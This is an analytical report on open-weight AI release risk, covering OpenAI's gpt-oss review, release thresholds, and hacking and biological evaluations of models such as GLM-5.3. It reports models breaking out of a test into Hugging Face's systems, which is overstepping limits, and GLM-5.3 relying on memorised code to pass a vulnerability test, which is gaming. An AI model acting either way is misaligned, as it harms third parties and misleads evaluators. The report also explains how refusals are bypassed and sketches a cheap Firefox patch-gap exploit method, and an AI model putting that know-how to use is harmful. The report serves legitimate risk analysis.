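OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on the method before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models. METR published an account of its part in October 2025. OpenAI had asked it whether the experiments could show if a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b up to High, but not whether publishing the weights was a good idea. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

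METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, and METR counted eight. METR considered five of the urgent ones done and one partly done. Two of OpenAI's changes affected ProtocolQA, the test of published laboratory procedures. An earlier version had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training material closer to the test, so that a low score would be less likely to reflect poor preparation. Other changes clarified what resources the imagined attacker had and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

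METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. The assessment could therefore depend heavily on this one test and on how OpenAI weighed it against the others.

METR's unresolved recommendation was that OpenAI give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed, and explain the reasons for them. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check how OpenAI did the fine-tuning, but not how close the fine-tuned model came to the High threshold. The comparison with o3 does not solve this problem, since OpenAI considers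 o3 acceptable because it too was below the unpublished threshold.

The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publishes the result, which someone with bad intentions could then develop further without a large budget.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version. The removed passage concerned the same disputed criteria. OpenAI reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. This is a respectable record for a company under no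 obligation to invite criticism, and the review improved the study. But OpenAI chose the people who checked its method and set the terms of their review.

### Absolute danger and marginal risk

OpenAI reached two conclusions about gpt-oss. The first, that the model was below High, concerns absolute danger, or how much harm people could do with it. The second, that it added little to existing open-weight models, concerns marginal risk, or how much more harm people could do with it than they already could. High in biology is also defined by comparison, but with the tools of 2021, so its baseline is fixed, while the baseline for marginal risk rises whenever anyone publishes a better model.

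The capability of other open-weight models rose during the gpt-oss study. OpenAI began by comparing its model mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that they were good enough that gpt-oss was no longer a significant advance. If OpenAI had finished its tests a few weeks earlier, the same weights would have looked like a somewhat larger advance.

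When developers compare each release only with the models already available, a series of small increases can cross a danger threshold without anyone intending it. Suppose the High threshold is 100 on some scale of dangerous ability, the best open-weight model is at 60, and every developer allows a new release to be up to 10% more capable than the best one available. The next five models could reach 66, 73, 80, 88 and 97, and the sixth could reach 106. Each developer, including the one whose model crossed the threshold, could truthfully report a small marginal risk. A comparison with a fixed baseline would have shown the total rise at every step.

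Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some results in the gpt-oss study have confidence intervals several percentage points wide, so a model that is three points better than its predecessor may be statistically indistinguishable from it. Five such releases would add 15 points, even though no comparison between consecutive models had detected a difference. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open-weight releases could otherwise reach high or critical levels without any clear jump.

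Developers can reasonably reply that withholding a model prevents very little misuse if a rival's model with the same abilities can already be downloaded, since anyone who wants to misuse such a model will use the rival's. Withholding it also stops researchers, companies and people defending computer systems from doing any good they would have done with it. On this view, a single developer shouldn't be judged on absolute danger, because no single developer controls it.

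This is convincing when the two models are interchangeable, but test scores alone cannot show that they are. Wallace and colleagues mention that models may also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune, which their comparison leaves out. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes, whereas the standard version of GLM-5.3 needs eight GPUs. A small model that matched a very large one on every test would still let many more people use the same ability.

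The reply also justifies releasing a model only if it is no more dangerous than those already available. In the chain above, the total rose because each developer went a little further than the last. If each had only matched the one before, the total would have stayed at 60. The developer of the model at 106 could not claim that anyone intent on misuse would have found an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

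OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition would be difficult to meet with open weights, because two models whose refusals anyone can remove for a few thousand dollars offer much the same protection against determined misusers.

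### Why open weights may need a lower line

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, in July 2025, less than a month before gpt-oss. According to the product's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to meet that threshold. OpenAI could accept the risk that the model met the threshold because it kept control after release and could strengthen the safeguards if they proved too weak, or withdraw the model if it proved more dangerous than expected.

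A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but, as Tse and colleagues observe, cannot close an open model, so there is reason to treat uncertainty differently before releasing weights. OpenAI sometimes assumes that a model has crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule it out. If that assumption is wrong for a hosted model, the result is some delay and some unnecessary safeguards. The equivalent rule for an open-weight model would be to publish only when tests can rule out that it has crossed the threshold, which is stricter than requiring only that they find no proof that it has.

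A developer's understanding of its own model can also change quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. By September 1, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra did have this ability. Because Astra was still on OpenAI's own computers, the company could delay parts of the model's development and release while it added protections.

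A test before release also tends to underestimate what people will eventually do with a model. Users find better ways to prompt it, connect it to better tools or combine it with other models, all of which can raise its abilities without changing the weights. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. When a new technique appears, the host of a closed model can test again and adjust the safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't adjust the copies already in use.

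The hacking results for gpt-oss show how this might happen. The model often failed because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily, and better supporting software can compensate for some of that. Wallace and colleagues mention earlier work that improved results with systems that track progress and hand parts of a task to other agents, but their own setup had no such system. A low score on these tests may therefore reflect the tools of 2025 more than what the weights will be able to do later. A model that failed because it lacked specialist knowledge would be harder to improve with outside software, although a browser can supply some of that knowledge.

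The margin depends on how much the tests understate the model's present ability and how much later methods will add, and a developer can only guess at both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker could get 10% more out of a model today than the developer's tests did, and that better tools will add another 20% while people are still using it. To keep the model's score below 100 even then, the developer would have to hold it back if it scored more than 100 ÷ (1.1 × 1.2), or about 76, in testing. If later tools added 50%, the limit would fall to about 61.

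The risk of releasing a given model can also fall over time. Defenders patch software and learn what to look for, and once better models are freely available, an old one adds little to what attackers can already do. Tse and colleagues suggest that when a community of users finds and fixes problems together, developers may be able to raise thresholds for open-weight models again. Developers can raise a low threshold later if defences improve, but they cannot recall a model they published under a high one. This favours starting low, much more so when the possible harm is catastrophic than when it is minor.

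Models are improving too fast for a developer to reuse an old result for a new model. In August 2025, every model that OpenAI had tested was well below High in hacking. OpenAI says that in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High, and a year after gpt-oss it was dealing with one it rated Critical. Wallace and colleagues had already written that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High, and that safe releases would then need new methods, including ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks.

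### A framework without a number

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues tried to work out how developers should set such limits for open weights. Their framework is notable partly because Z.ai, which publishes some of the most capable open-weight models, helped to write it. They ask a developer to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model, and what oversight there is. For open weights this could be almost anywhere, with none.
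- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. This includes malicious users, but also accidents and unexpected behaviour in versions that other people have modified.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible without its safeguards. The developer should look especially at bottleneck abilities, the ones whose absence would prevent a particular kind of harm.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

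The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. The worked example compares R with T in a similar way, but the framework relies on an overall judgement rather than a formula. ProtocolQA is a fair example of a test aimed at a bottleneck, because a model that can recall many facts about viruses but cannot work out why an experiment failed would leave a novice stuck in the laboratory.

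The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards or fine-tuned the model to do harm, so the developer can publish the weights. OpenAI applied essentially this test to gpt-oss. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with additional measures. For a hosted model, these could include identity checks and filters, but they do not work on downloaded weights, so the framework recommends restricted or gradual release instead. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The developer should also repeat the relevant tests whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes significantly.

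Tse and colleagues do not specify the level of ability at which an open-weight model becomes too dangerous, either as a number or as a description. They write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They borrow their warning levels from a companion framework for AI models in general and argue that the limit for open weights should be lower. They do not say how much lower, so a developer could follow all of their advice and still choose almost any margin.

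Their advice on testing could also let danger accumulate. They recommend the most intensive tests for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones, and only light tests for models well below them. This saves effort when the best closed models are fairly safe. But with Astra at Critical, an open-weight model could be well behind it and still be at High. The case for testing such a model thoroughly before release is as strong as it was when no closed model had reached High. The framework's periodic review of cumulative risk would catch the problem only if developers compared each new model with a fixed level of danger as well as with the current best closed model.

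## Are refusals still enough for the hacking abilities of open-weight models?

By June 2026, open-weight models had roughly reached the level of hacking ability at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from February 2026. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in hacking that month. Z.ai announced the much stronger GLM-5.3 in August.

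Refusals do little to limit the hacking abilities of open-weight models, even when no one has removed the refusal training. In 2026, unaltered models attempted nearly all the hacking tasks that evaluators gave them. It is harder to say whether the remaining risk is already too high, because there is far more evidence about what the models can do in tests than about what attackers have done with them.

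### What the tests ask a model to do

To break into a system through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw, write an exploit for it and often move from the first machine to others on the same network. Each of the main tests covers part of this work.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find and analyse past flaws in large software projects (1,507 tasks from 188 projects) |
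| ExploitBench | Build the most powerful exploit it can for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits |
| Binary Exploitation | Take full control of a running program (100 tasks from open-source projects) |
| AISI's narrow tasks | Solve 70 short problems, from novice level to those needing ten or more years' experience |
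| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours |
| CyScenarioBench | Plan and carry out attacks with several dependent stages (13 scenarios drawn from real incidents) |

ExploitBench gives credit in stages. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 16 achievements for each flaw, from crashing the program, through reading and changing its memory, to running any code the attacker likes, which is the most serious because it lets the attacker take over the target. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers wrote that their main worry about Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026, was that it could use flaws to gain partial control of a program and then combine these gains into a complete attack.

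Most of these targets do not respond to attacks. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a route in, so a model could complete it and still fail against a well-run company. But ability in tests can carry over to real systems. The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 began when OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym with their usual safeguards off. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that the models, while trying to solve the test, exploited a previously unknown flaw and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

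### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out on June 16, 2026. It scored 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. On The Last Ones, it reached step 11 on average.

Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 a month later. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly above its score in CAISI's earlier report. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it network access. The best American models did much better, reaching step 28.5 on average.

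GLM-5.3 was a bigger advance. CAISI gave it 61% on ExploitBench in September, though CAISI may have counted more generously than in July. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Anthropic's tests on Binary Exploitation, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. Vonk reports that Anthropic regards the rise from zero as crossing a threshold.

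Anthropic's researchers also tested the new models by hand. One of them set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a private copy of a popular browser, spending less than an hour of their own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from a known flaw in Chrome. That took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Two sessions are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed, but both of these succeeded with little human labour.

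Moonshot AI took a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training and aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It promised to publish the weights by November 4. Until then, Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, nobody outside the company could check its figures. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, thought the early figures suggested the model might still be stronger than GLM-5.3 at some kinds of exploitation. If so, open-weight hacking ability may keep rising even when a developer tries to limit it.

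### Is GLM-5.3 close to the frontier or well behind it?

The published results for GLM-5.3 seem to contradict each other. Vonk gives Anthropic's and CAISI's figures, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Compared with | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 (14%), Claude Mythos Preview | Complete exploits only |
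| Anthropic | Binary Exploitation | 4% | 6%, Claude Mythos Preview | Full control only |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100%, best US score | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4%, best US score | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0%, Claude Mythos 5 | Partial credit |
| Z.ai | CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8%, Claude Mythos 5 | Known flaws found |

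Much of the contradiction comes from the choice of comparison model. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, while CAISI compared it with the best American score available in September. In July, CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57% on ExploitBench, slightly below GLM-5.3's score in September. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because GLM-5.3's was the best of three attempts, which raises a score, and CAISI may not have scored Mythos Preview that way. Still, they are consistent with Anthropic's finding that the two models are close. GLM-5.3 was near April's best closed model but far behind September's, because closed models had improved so much in between.

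A model's measured hacking ability also depends on whether the benchmark gives partial credit. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without ever running arbitrary code, so it would have scored zero if only complete exploits counted. Partial credit shows how close a model is to a complete exploit, which helps predict what the next model will do. Counting only complete exploits is a better measure of what an attacker could use now, but it can miss a large difference between two models that both rarely succeed, if one usually fails at the last step and the other at the first.

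Counting only the best of three attempts, as CAISI does, can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's 410 attempts work out at ten for each of the 41 flaws, and GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of them. It could have exploited the same five flaws every time and the rest never, or had about a one-in-eight chance with every flaw. Under CAISI's rule, its score for complete exploits would be 12% in the first case and about 32% in the second. The best attempt matters more for attackers who can keep trying on a private copy of a program, and the average matters more for those who may get only one chance.

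The differences between the two models in Anthropic's comparison, six successes in 410 attempts and two in 100, could also easily be chance, so these tests cannot establish which model is better. Counts of complete exploits from different laboratories are not directly comparable either. AISI and CAISI reported in July that the most capable closed models ran arbitrary code on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, whereas Claude Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts. Different models, time limits or definitions of a complete exploit could explain the gap.

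Z.ai's own results show that the kind of skill matters too. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Mythos 5 by less than one point on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, but was 24 points behind at exploiting them. Memory may account for some of its CyberGym score, because the benchmark uses well-known public software. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that its researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the correct version of a program can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous. Such memory would help much less with a flaw nobody has found yet.

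In Irregular's main test, CyScenarioBench, GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leading models. In those three scenarios, the model moved from one compromised application to other machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. Counting scenarios completed at least once doesn't measure reliability, but the model's failure in the other ten suggests that it is far from a dependable replacement for a skilled attacker.

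In Anthropic's and CAISI's comparisons, the American models had their safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what members of the public can get them to do. Vonk points out that anyone can download GLM-5.3, while only vetted users can get closed models of similar ability without safeguards. For an anonymous attacker, a model several months behind may be the best one available.

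### How many months behind?

The open-weight lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Three organisations estimated it for hacking in 2026:

- **AISI: 4 to 7 months.** In July, it found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on narrow tasks and one released just under seven months earlier on simulated networks. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.
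- **CAISI: about 4 months.** This is its September estimate for GLM-5.3, on a measure that combines several tests.
- **Epoch AI: 6 to 7 months.** Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also measured GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's own combined index.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. Short tasks test particular skills, while a simulated network also requires the model to follow a plan over many steps. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck on the network because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of the longer task. It considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also says its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

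CAISI and Epoch AI measured the same model, so the difference between their estimates must come from the tests or the calculation. A sudden jump in closed models' abilities could produce a difference of this size. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a model released in mid-August scored just below those two, an estimate based on the last closed model it fully matched would go back to February, a lag of six months. An estimate that fits a smooth line through all the closed models might give a lag of four months. One or two points in the score can therefore shift the estimate by two months.

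These figures also describe the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. If GLM-5.3 was four months behind in August and no better open-weight model had followed, the lag would have grown to nearly eight months by December. Closed models kept improving. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Both OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking disabled, broke into it in every run they completed, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to do.

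AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. If a lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy would appear in the first half of 2027. This date is a guess, and AISI warned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps. A long lag also doesn't make an open-weight model safe if the best closed models are very dangerous.

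### What GLM-5.3 did to Firefox

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack software that people use. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the experiment, which focused on the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing the code that fixes a flaw and users receiving the update. Firefox is open source, so an attacker can see a fix before it reaches users and work out what it repairs. This used to take so much time and expertise that most attackers didn't try.

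The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that had been public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. They worked offline on their own copies of the browser. An attack counted as a success if just opening a web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest success took 12 hours.

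Preparing the experiment cost far more. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, mostly on building a realistic test environment and on early trials. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and few such hackers have $100,000. But an attacker would pay for the preparation only once, and could share or sell the result. Developing an attack for each weekly version of Firefox would then cost about $52,000 a year. Each attack would be ready within two days and remain useful for about five, until the next update.

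This result is limited because the attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also depended on a separate flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it in version 159.0 on October 27. The fix should make similar attacks harder, though GLM-5.3 might find another flaw to use instead.

The other limit is that GLM-5.3 failed to break into Chrome after the team had spent about $100,000 on computing. Anthropic succeeded against Chrome for $20, but that session began with one known flaw, whereas Epoch AI needed a complete attack on a current release. The failure suggests that good defences still make a large difference. Ament and colleagues don't consider it strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

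### Refusals that nobody had to remove

GLM-5.3 did not refuse any part of the Firefox experiment, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. Irregular tested the version of the model that Z.ai officially released, and it also refused none of the 13 scenarios.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 help to explain this. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. Publicly known tricks for getting round refusals tended to make its answers less detailed. But the model never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, each lasting up to 300 exchanges. Its refusal training had taught it to recognise a stated bad intention. A request to build an exploit doesn't have to include one, because security researchers also build exploits to find out how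 serious a flaw is and to test the repair.

Better refusal training could close some of this gap, but a model that refused to build any exploits would be less useful to defenders. Attackers would lie to a model that asked users for their reasons.

Removing the refusals, which costs a few thousand dollars at most, therefore adds less for hacking than one might expect. It helps attackers who would rather give openly criminal instructions than disguise them. A developer that tested such a model on exploit development with its refusals in place would get a fairly accurate idea of what attackers could do with it, at least until the attackers trained it further or gave it better tools.

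Openness matters more here than refusal removal. Anyone can run GLM-5.3 without an account that a provider could close. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could use it on about 70 targets for the cost of one attempt with Opus.

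### Attacks in autumn 2026

How attackers used these abilities is less clear. In September 2026, Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals were certainly using AI to improve fraudulent emails, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks, but he had seen no increase in their use of zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's maker). He argued that criminals had no reason to do extra work because they could still make a good living from flaws several years old.

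A wave of vulnerability disclosures followed in October. A large number of disclosures may mean that defenders are doing well, not that attacks have increased. Defenders using closed models found many of the flaws that AI discovered in 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* reports OpenAI's statement that its restricted model GPT-6 Cyber had identified 81 severe flaws in Firefox. But the Firefox experiment suggests that such a wave could also help attackers, because each published fix gives clues about the flaw it repairs, and a cheap model can now investigate many fixes at once.

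In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

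Open-weight models contributed to this, since the British agency named them as one of the attackers' two sources, but how much is unknown. The rise began just after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, which suggests a link, but resold access to other models was available at the same time. An attacker who lost one source might have switched to the other.

It is even harder to establish whether removing refusals helped an attacker. An investigator would need to know which model the attacker used, whether someone had altered it, and whether the original would have refused. If the model ran on the attacker's own machine, its developer has no records that would help. In most cases the attacker would have had little need to remove the refusals, judging by how readily the unaltered models built exploits in tests.

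The attacks so far look more like an increase in ordinary crime than the appearance of a new kind of attacker. AI seems to have increased the harm done by people of modest skill, while the harm a determined expert group could do has shown up mainly in tests. Refusals have not stopped ordinary attacks, but patching and other routine defences work well against them. The FBI's warning is more worrying because the targets include power companies, though an attempted attack on one does not necessarily cause a power cut.

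This offers little reassurance about 2027, because the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for only about three months when the British agency reported, and criminals need time to build new tools. Sanabria expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can do the entire job for them. GLM-5.3 could already do the entire job against Firefox after someone else had spent $100,000 on preparation.

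## Are refusals still enough for biological and chemical weapons?

Refusals in open-weight models probably prevent little of the potential harm from biological weapons, because the few people able to carry out a serious attack are also the ones refusals are least likely to stop. So far, the difficulty of the physical work has been the main protection. By mid-2026, open-weight models had probably reached the level of biological ability at which American developers put extra safeguards on their closed models. It is much less clear that a model at that level makes an attack considerably more likely.

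### Rare attempts and very large harms

Computer break-ins happen every day, so investigators can count them and look for changes, but biological and chemical attacks are rare. CTC Sentinel's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that terrorists since September 2001 have only experimented with crude weapons of this kind, which killed few people. The anthrax letters of October 2001 killed five, CTC Sentinel notes. Another CTC Sentinel article, from May 2026, argues that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the threats people expect from AI remain hypothetical.

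At worst, a biological attack could do far more harm than most hacking, because a contagious disease can keep spreading long after the attacker stops. Defenders are also slower. Mozilla could fix a flaw in Firefox and send users the update, whereas developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes months at best. However, a biological attacker has to obtain materials and do skilled work by hand, which a language model cannot do for them.

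Because of these differences, casual misusers add almost nothing to the risk of an attack that takes months of laboratory work, so it hardly matters how well refusals work on them. The residual risk is then roughly n₂(1 − s₂)h₂, the formula's term for determined misusers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups would seriously attempt a biological attack, and that without AI each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of starting an epidemic that kills 10 million people. That is 100 expected deaths per group and 1,000 in total. A model that multiplied each group's chance by 1.4 would add 400 expected deaths, and one that multiplied it by ten would add 9,000. Refusals that kept one group in twenty from getting the model's help would prevent 20 of the 400, or 450 of the 9,000.

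In this example, the chance that any group succeeds is about 1 in 10,000 without AI and 1 in 1,000 with the more dangerous model. An attack is unlikely in either case, so the absence of attacks is very weak evidence that a model is safe.

Attempts to misuse a model may be easier to observe than attacks, but only on hosted models. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. This does not prove they wanted a weapon, since people may hide their location for other reasons. But Anthropic could notice them, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done.

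The risk from chemical weapons falls somewhere between that of hacking and that of contagious disease, because a chemical harms only the people it reaches and doesn't keep spreading as an infection can. OpenAI uses one threshold for both biology and chemistry, but the detailed evidence below comes from biology, so it applies less firmly to chemical weapons.

### What the open-weight lag implies

One reason to think that open-weight models have already become too dangerous for refusals alone comes from comparing them with older closed models:

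1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies did this as a precaution, before they had established that the models were dangerous enough to need it.
2. OpenAI went on treating its leading models as High in biology and chemistry. These included GPT-5.2, from December 2025.
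3. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2.
4. If the two models are also similar in biology, anyone can now download a model about as capable as one that OpenAI would offer only behind strong safeguards, and can cheaply remove its refusals.

The third step is the weakest, because a model can be good at programming and poor at biology. The lag varied even between AISI's two kinds of hacking test. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, but its lag in biology could be different from both.

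But the conclusion does not depend on the lag being exactly six months. ChatGPT agent, the first model that OpenAI treated as High, came out 11 months before GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4 came out nearly 13 months before it. If closed models did not get worse at biology in the meantime, GLM-5.2 would fall short of ChatGPT agent only if it were at least 11 months behind in biology, almost twice its overall lag.

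CAISI's science results suggest that GLM-5.2 is closer than that. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5%, with margins of error of about three points each. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Opus 4.8. It did much worse at translating programs between programming languages, scoring 41.7% to GPT-5.5's 78.0%. Its weakness in software may therefore make its overall lag longer than its lag in science. The science tests use short answers, though, and do not show whether a model can work out why an experiment failed.

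More direct evidence comes from SaferAI's evaluation, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having High capability in biology. The gpt-oss study had already found open-weight models close to o3 on several biology tests in August 2025. Together, these findings make it likely that GLM-5.2 is as capable in biology as the models that prompted the precautions of 2025.

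### A precaution is not proof of danger

It is harder to say how dangerous those models were. OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence, but Anthropic had somewhat more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude gave novices notable help with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons in Anthropic's own trials, and that this contributed to the stricter safety level for Opus 4. It also notes that earlier studies of this kind had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

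Developers still disagree about similar models. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, summarise where three companies stood in mid-2026:

- **Anthropic** judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds to pursue known biological weapons, but that it did not reach the next threshold, which concerns experts and new kinds of weapon.
- **OpenAI** kept GPT-5.5 at High.
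- **Google DeepMind** placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, although Gemini 3 Pro had reached an earlier warning level.

Google DeepMind nevertheless added precautionary safeguards to both of its models. The three companies disagree about whether models of this generation are dangerous, but none relied solely on its own assessment, even for products it could change or withdraw. Z.ai could not change or withdraw copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded, and The Next Web reports that it published no safety framework for the model.

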